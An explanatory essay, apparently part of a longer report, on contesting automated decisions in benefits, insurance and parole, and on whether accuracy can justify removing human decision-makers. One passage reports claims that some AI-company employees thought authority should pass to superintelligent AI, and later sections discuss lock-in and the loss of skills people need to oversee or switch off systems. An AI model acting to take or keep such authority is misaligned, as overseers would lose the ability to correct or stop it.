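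Common explanation tools can reveal that a model behaves oddly without showing that it got a particular case wrong. Suppose a tool shows that a rejected borrower would have had a better chance of approval if she had asked for a larger loan. This is suspicious because larger loans are usually harder to repay, but the model could be wrong about larger loans and still be right to refuse the one she requested. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense shows, at most, an error somewhere among similar cases.

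### Inputs, rival models and overlooked facts

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should, by an organisation's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that an input was wrong. The office would show the claimant the data it used and let her test the system with different values. If she enters weekly wages of 190 and the system approves her claim, she knows that the misread payslip caused the refusal. She still has to prove that 190 is correct, which is harder if an employer has reported someone else's wages under her number.

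Another kind of evidence is that models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about particular people. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the office's supplier trains 100 equally accurate models, of which 70 refuse the claimant and 30 approve her. Whether the data justify approval or refusal, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

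The 70 to 30 split between the models shows that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case. It does not mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because the 70 models that refused her may all be right. Agreement between the models is less informative, because all 100 may refuse her if they receive the same misread payslip.

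The last kind is a relevant fact that the system never used. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she might have handwritten notes and earlier drafts that show she wrote it herself. Querying the software would not help her, because it has no input for drafts. She needs a person who can consider the new evidence and overrule the result.

### What 168 legal cases show about evidence

Stewart makes a similar proposal based on 168 legal cases about algorithms from 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none.

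In one successful case, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law examined the results of a tutoring company's hiring software and showed that it screened out older applicants. The company settled for $365,000. By contrast, the defendant in Wisconsin's COMPAS case could not verify his risk score and lost.

The gap between the two success rates probably exaggerates the value of evidence. Stewart acknowledges that the cases are a selective sample, since people with weak claims rarely reach court. The method may widen the gap further. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded "partial" access if people could make specific, testable claims about the system, so strong cases were more likely to count as having evidence. Also, 17 of the 28 cases without access had not ended. Even full access is not always enough to win. All six cases against online platforms failed despite it, because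 US law protects platforms from liability.

Stewart argues for wider access on grounds of fairness, because a person should be able to test the claims made about her, but does not claim that it would produce the same success rate. Under the proposal, people could query a system before they sue and without seeing its code. Courts can already order companies to disclose evidence, but this can be slow. In the UnitedHealth case, patients who sued in November 2023 were still arguing over documents in February 2026.

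Organisations will worry that people could use queries to learn how to cheat, a concern business groups have raised about disclosing scores in Colorado. The risk is real for a fraud detector but small for a benefit rule that the law already makes public. To reduce this risk, Freiesleben and colleagues would allow only a limited set of relevant queries, and Stewart would have licensed representatives make the queries in high-risk areas.

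### Who reviews the appeal, and what happens meanwhile

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Marketplace and Medicaid plans don't have this automatic review. The health department's inspector general has suggested that it makes Medicare Advantage insurers check their denials more carefully, which could help explain why they reverse more of them. This is plausible, but KFF's figures cannot confirm it because patients and treatments also differ between the types of plan.

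The strongest argument for sending rejected appeals to an outside reviewer automatically is that few patients do so themselves. Marketplace patients took only about 4 per cent of their rejected appeals to an outside reviewer in 2024. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 per cent of consumers believed they had a right to an outside appeal. Federal rules also limit outside review to disputes about medical necessity, which made up 5 per cent of the reasons for denial. Yet outside reviewers do find mistakes. In a study of four states cited by KFF, they overturned almost half of all the denials they reviewed, and 30 per cent of the denials of cancer genetic tests.

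In the benefits office, an automatic second review could help the four wrongly refused claimants who appealed and lost, but not the 180 who never appealed.

Pausing a decision during an appeal protects people while they wait. Without a pause, a person with a good case may give up because she cannot wait for the result. Some patients told the Commonwealth Fund that, before their insurer had answered their appeal, their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the bill to debt collectors. One man paid for laboratory tests his insurer had refused to cover, without appealing, because he was afraid of damaging his credit record.

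Pausing a decision during an appeal is easiest when the office wants to collect a debt, as under Robodebt, or stop an existing payment. If the office keeps paying someone $200 a week during a six-week appeal and she then loses, it has spent $1,200 that it may not recover. That possible loss gives the office a reason to decide appeals quickly, though the continued payments may also encourage people with weak cases to appeal. A pause is less useful for a new claim, because the claimant is not receiving anything yet. The office could instead set a short deadline for deciding the appeal or make an emergency payment.

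### Making one appeal help other people

An automated system can make the same mistake in many cases, so staff who find the mistake through one successful appeal can correct the other cases too. Suppose 60 of the office's 200 wrongful refusals occurred because the system counted student loans as income. At the rates above, about five of the 16 successful appellants would be students. If the office then searched for every other refusal in which the system had counted a student loan, it could correct another 55 without further appeals, raising the total from 16 to 71.

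To correct other decisions with the same fault, the office has to record why each appeal succeeded and search its past decisions for that fault. Someone must also have a duty to act. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department kept using it. The search will not find one-off errors such as a misread payslip, so the office still needs to reinvestigate a random sample of decisions.

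Reversals can also serve as a warning. If successful appeals about student loans jump from 2 a month to 20, the office should find out why before it refuses more students. US insurers do not have to publish appeal results by type of treatment or reason, so outsiders cannot spot such patterns. As of March 2026, the federal government had not used its marketplace denial data to oversee insurers.

Massachusetts has used similar data to remove a source of wrong decisions. In 2025 the state made insurers submit detailed figures on prior authorisation for each type of care. It later banned insurers from requiring prior authorisation for many services, including some they nearly always approved, such as physical therapy.

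Training a system only on reversals would be risky, because the people who appeal are not typical. If students appeal often and farm workers hardly ever do, the system will improve for students, while its refusals of farm workers will appear correct because few are challenged. A low reversal rate is also a poor target for managers, because an office could meet it by rejecting more appeals.

### Appeals written by AI

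In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) encourages patients to use AI to write their appeals. A chatbot could help with two of the obstacles the Commonwealth Fund found by explaining patients' rights and telling them where to send an appeal. But it cannot supply a missing medical record, and it may invent a fact that damages a patient's case.

There is little evidence so far on whether AI-written appeals succeed more often or whether they overwhelm reviewers. The effect will depend on who uses the tools and whether offices add reviewers. Suppose a benefits office refuses 2,000 claimants and 80 of them appeal, including 20 it wrongly refused. It spends an hour on each appeal. If half of the refused claimants appeal with AI's help, the office gets 1,000 appeals, 100 of them from people it wrongly refused. If it still has only 80 hours to review them, it can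 spend less than five minutes on each.

Reviews that short will miss many errors. But even if the success rate for wrongly refused claimants fell from 80 to 20 per cent, 20 out of 100 would win, compared with 16 out of 20 before. Each person with a strong case would have a much smaller chance of winning, though, and hurried reviewers might also grant claims they should reject. If the office instead kept spending an hour on each appeal without hiring anyone, people at the back of the queue would wait more than 12 times as long.

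The office could use AI to group appeals that raise the same problem, and have a person decide how to handle each group. It could also correct obvious data errors without a full appeal. Automatically rejecting automatically written appeals would leave wrongly refused people no better off. More appeals could still improve the first decisions. An organisation that expects most people to accept a refusal has little financial reason to avoid wrong ones, but if half of them appeal, each careless refusal costs it more.

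## Should some decisions stay with people even if AI makes fewer errors?

Suppose the benefits office tests its system properly and finds that it would wrongly refuse 200 people a year, while clerks would wrongly refuse 400. Suppose also that the system would wrongly approve no more claims than the clerks would. Some people think the office should let the system decide. Others think claimants have a right to a decision by a person, even if that means more mistakes.

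### A duty to use the more accurate system

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that when AI outperforms people, people should have a right to demand it and organisations should have a duty to use it. She thinks the law should prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. She mainly objects that lawmakers judge AI's failures in absolute terms and rarely ask how often people fail at the same task. She wants them to compare AI and people on performance, access, opacity, how easy failures are to trace, capacity to improve, and liability. A clerk may do badly on several of these, since clerks cannot always explain why they believed one claimant and doubted another.

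Aviation already has a rule of this kind, which lets planes fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel also defends the California governor's vetoes, in 2023 and 2024, of bills requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, because a person who overrides the truck could make the road less safe. She thinks governments should deal with job losses separately, for example through retraining and social welfare.

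This argument, like the objection that waiting for more evidence does harm, is about the people the existing process harms. If the office keeps its clerks, 200 more people a year will go without money they are entitled to.

Lobel's evidence is uneven, however. She writes that tools such as COMPAS reduce overall racial bias, but such scores are not very accurate, and judges in a randomised trial did no better with one than without it. She also cites a study in which software improved the work of child welfare caseworkers. That is a reason to give caseworkers the software, but a ban on human intervention would need evidence that the software does better without them.

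### A right to a human decision

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when a person's life or liberty is at stake, a decision by AI can be an injustice even if it is correct and human experts agree with it. The paper draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", the respect due to anyone simply because they are a person. On this view, respect requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision and shares the vulnerability of the person it affects. Unlike software, a judge who sends someone to prison could lose her own freedom one day and knows what she is taking away.

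Another argument is that some decisions require discretion. Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also warn that relying too much on what can be counted changes the decision. Suppose the law lets the benefits office cancel a debt if collecting it would be "unreasonably harsh", and the office's software turns this into a score based on income and savings. A woman who missed a deadline while her father was dying may score badly because the form has no field for that. The software would be consistently applying a different rule from the one the legislature passed.

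The human rights lawyer Yuval Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights that would include a right to a human decision where important interests are at stake, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany publishes white paper*. Shany (2025) also acknowledges, in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, that more accurate AI could improve the protection of human rights in areas such as health and workplace safety.

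In the benefits office, a right to a human decision would cause 200 extra wrongful refusals a year. The right is easier to defend if it covers only decisions about life and liberty, or decisions that legally require judgement. It also requires a person who makes the decision rather than just approving it. A clerk who approves a refusal in ten seconds has not taken moral responsibility for it in any serious sense, and Green would add that her signature may make a faulty system look acceptable.

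*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would let either a person or a machine make a harmful decision, but only after taking due care to establish that the general rule fits the individual. The more serious the harm, the more confident the decision-maker has to be. The right is to this care rather than to a correct answer, so a system violates it by denying parole without checking whether the prisoner resembles the people in its data, even if the prisoner would have reoffended. A parole board that investigates thoroughly respects the right even when it gets a case wrong.

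### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right to have a person decide. He argues that none of four possible grounds justifies such a right: that people are more accurate, that individuals should be able to take part and give reasons, that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and that automation has wider social harms, such as concentrating power.

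The second ground seems strong in the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only when a conscientious employee looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review would also help people whose refusals were correct, and that reviewers cannot easily tell correct refusals from mistaken ones. People with money or education may be the most likely to appeal. In *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, a shorter version of his argument published in Psyche, he gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised.

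Huq also gives a real example of discretion making results worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people it rates as a 30 per cent risk go on to reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions,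 whether people or machines make them.

Huq would not let machines make decisions that involve moral judgement, or those for which there is too little data or no measurable outcome to predict. He therefore agrees with Solove and Matsumi about some of the hardest cases. But he doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. Welfare recipients often face stigma, and some might find it less humiliating to deal with software than with an official.

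Huq's right is weak because it concerns only a system's overall performance. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time may be well calibrated and still record a claimant's weekly wages of 190 as 1,900. She needs a way to correct her own case. Huq correctly argues that appeals can add errors, as when clerks reverse 90 correct refusals while fixing 80 wrong ones. But that objection has less force against letting her correct the figure and having the system decide again, which would not require a human decision.

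### Predictions that accuracy cannot justify

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to a narrower group of systems. These use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, such as whether they will commit a crime or repay a loan, and base a decision about them on that prediction. A system that checks whether a claimant's income is below a limit makes no such prediction, so the objection would not apply to most of the benefits office's work. It would apply if the office refused people because software predicted that they would commit fraud.

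A fictional example illustrates the objection. A US state replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But where a teenager lives turns out to be a strong predictor, so families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to dispute.

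Better predictions would not solve some of these problems. A court might jail a defendant because it correctly predicts that he will miss his hearing, when a reminder and bus fare might have got him there. The measured outcome can also differ from what the organisation cares about. One tool chose patients for extra medical care by predicting their healthcare costs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little. Even with perfect cost predictions, the tool would have passed over many of them.

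Wang and colleagues call predictive optimisation systems "illegitimate by default", but a developer can overcome that presumption by showing how a system avoids the problems. The justification required depends on the stakes, so detention before trial needs much more than an advert for a holiday. A flawed system may still be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, the researchers make a slightly different claim, that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver what its developers promise.

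To support the presumption, they examined eight prominent systems for seven flaws, including decisions that are hard to contest and unequal performance between groups. They found some evidence of every flaw in every system. But the evidence was partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 pairings of system and flaw, which they attribute partly to developers' secrecy. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the results may not hold for less prominent ones.

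Some of their alternatives to prediction do not put a person in charge. A college could use a simple published rule, or hold a lottery among applicants who meet its minimum standard. A lottery involves even less human judgement than an algorithm, but a college that uses one openly acknowledges that nobody can predict which qualified applicants will do best.

### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

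US courts have a test for how much protection the constitution requires before the government takes something from a person. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man whose disability benefits had been stopped argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it;
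3. the government's interests, including the cost and administrative work of those safeguards.

The court decided that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped. It reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, that the decision to end them rested mainly on medical reports, and that he would get back pay if he later won. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and all had to sleep in one bed.

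Field evidence can supply much of what a court needs for the second factor. If 10 per cent of the benefits office's refusals are wrong and its clerks catch 40 per cent of those, 100 reviews will correct about four wrongful refusals. If a hearing with the claimant catches 80 per cent, 100 hearings will correct about eight. The court in 1976 had much poorer evidence. The two sides offered reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which cases they counted, and the court gave these figures little weight.

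No test of the system can settle the other two factors. An audit can measure how often the office wrongly refuses people, but not how bad it is to spend a year without the money or how much taxpayers should pay to prevent it. Even the second factor requires choosing which people's cases to count. The court considered the risk of error in typical cases rather than rare exceptions, so a system could do well on this factor while often making errors about people with irregular wages.

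None of the three factors is clearly about the value of having a person decide, apart from the results. The test therefore fits the views of Lobel and Huq, who care mainly about results, better than it fits the argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight*.

### Citron on due process for automated systems

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that the Mathews test works badly for software. A court that considers one person's case will usually find it too expensive to work out why a system made a mistake, even though correcting the fault may prevent the same mistake in thousands of other cases.

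Suppose a claimant who has lost $5,000 asks a court for an expert examination of the benefits system, and the expert charges $60,000. The court would probably refuse. But if the expert would find that the system counts student loans as income, causing 60 wrongful refusals a year, correcting the error would save claimants $300,000 a year. Citron wants courts to consider these future savings. Courts would have to estimate them before knowing what the expert will find, and a record of errors in similar cases would help.

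Citron's other main argument is that programmers can change the law without meaning to when they translate rules into code, which then determines what happens to people. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. She thinks this arguably created a new rule, which the public should have had a chance to comment on.

She recommends that systems record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so that the claimant could see the figure of 1,900. Officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies should also test the software on difficult cases before launch and whenever the policy changes.

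Citron would decide what to automate partly by the wording of the rule. Software is suitable for applying a fixed income limit, where consistency matters most, but not for deciding whether to excuse a late claim when the rule says an official "may" do so, because the law gives the official discretion. Software could still remind the official what to consider and record the reasons. This approach lets an office automate part of a decision, but a legislature can undermine it by replacing discretion with fixed limits because they are cheaper to run.

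### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about a much broader version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view compared it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer.

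Other executives had already argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

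On the day Axios published its report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to make society more efficient or secure. He opposed letting AI govern society but thought that letting it complete tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

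Amodei had earlier said, in a New York Times interview in February, that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even if their decisions are worse, which is incompatible with the view that only accuracy matters.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a cancer drug but much less so for a benefits office. Refusing one claim looks like a task, but deciding 10,000 claims a year, and interpreting the rules to do it, is part of governing. The slogans about human control don't settle the question, because people could remain in charge by deciding every claim or merely by keeping the power to switch the system off. Amodei accused rivals of repeating such slogans without building different products. All three men work for companies developing more autonomous AI, so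 what those companies build may be a better guide to their positions than what the men say.

### Can accuracy make up for a loss of legitimacy?

A decision is legitimate if the decision-maker has the right to make it, even if the result is wrong. People disagree most deeply about whether enough extra accuracy can make up for a loss of legitimacy.

Suppose a parole board wrongly keeps 50 people a year in prison, and an AI system would wrongly keep 49. Most people would probably prefer the board. If the system would wrongly keep only five, staying with the board would leave 45 more people wrongly in prison each year. People who would switch somewhere between 49 and five agree that a large enough drop in errors justifies giving up the human decision, and disagree only about how large. Anyone who rejects this and would stay with the board even at five would have to explain to those 45 people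 why a human decision was worth their imprisonment.

In practice, nobody is likely to have such clear figures. A prisoner who stays in prison can't show that he would not have reoffended, so the errors that matter most in this argument are the hardest to count. This weakens the accuracy argument for automating parole, but it does not show that the board is more accurate.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists kept the final decision and found more cancers with AI support than without it. If people using AI do as well as AI alone, an organisation can leave the decision with people without losing accuracy. It has to choose between the two when adding a person makes the results worse, as often happened in experiments where AI alone did better than people alone.

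### Can people take the decision back?

Delegating a decision is less risky if the office can return to its old process. That requires enough staff, but offices often cover the cost of automation by cutting staff. Citron reports that after automating, the Florida department that ran the state's benefits cut its workforce by 43 per cent. Texas expected to cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years.

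Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, each claim takes a clerk an hour, and a clerk works 1,600 hours a year. Deciding all the claims without the system would take six or seven clerks. Suppose the office has only two when it has to switch the system off. If it needs three months to hire and train more, about 2,500 claims will arrive in that time. The two clerks can decide 800 of them, leaving 1,700 people waiting. Managers facing that queue may prefer to leave a faulty system running.

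The law can also change to suit the software. Citron reports that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. After ten years of such choices, the rules might contain little discretion for a returning clerk to use, and going back to human decisions would then require new legislation as well as new staff. Crootof (2019) names this kind of danger in her title, *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*.

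The remaining staff may also forget how to decide a claim, as Mitchell and colleagues expect of people who oversee AI agents for a long time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar for society as a whole. Castro reports that he told an interviewer that in five, ten or 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", a prediction without evidence behind it. Even a modest loss of skill would matter in the benefits office, because audits depend on people who can work out the right answer. If nobody can, the office can no longer show that its system is more accurate than a person, which was the reason for delegating the decision. Lobel and Huq therefore have as much reason to worry about lost skills as people who want a human decision for its own sake.

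The office could keep its clerks in practice by having them decide a random 5 per cent of claims from scratch. At the error rates above, the clerks would wrongly refuse about 20 of those 500 claimants, compared with 10 if the system decided. The office could avoid some of these extra errors by comparing each clerk's decision with the system's before sending it, and reviewing any claim where the two differ.
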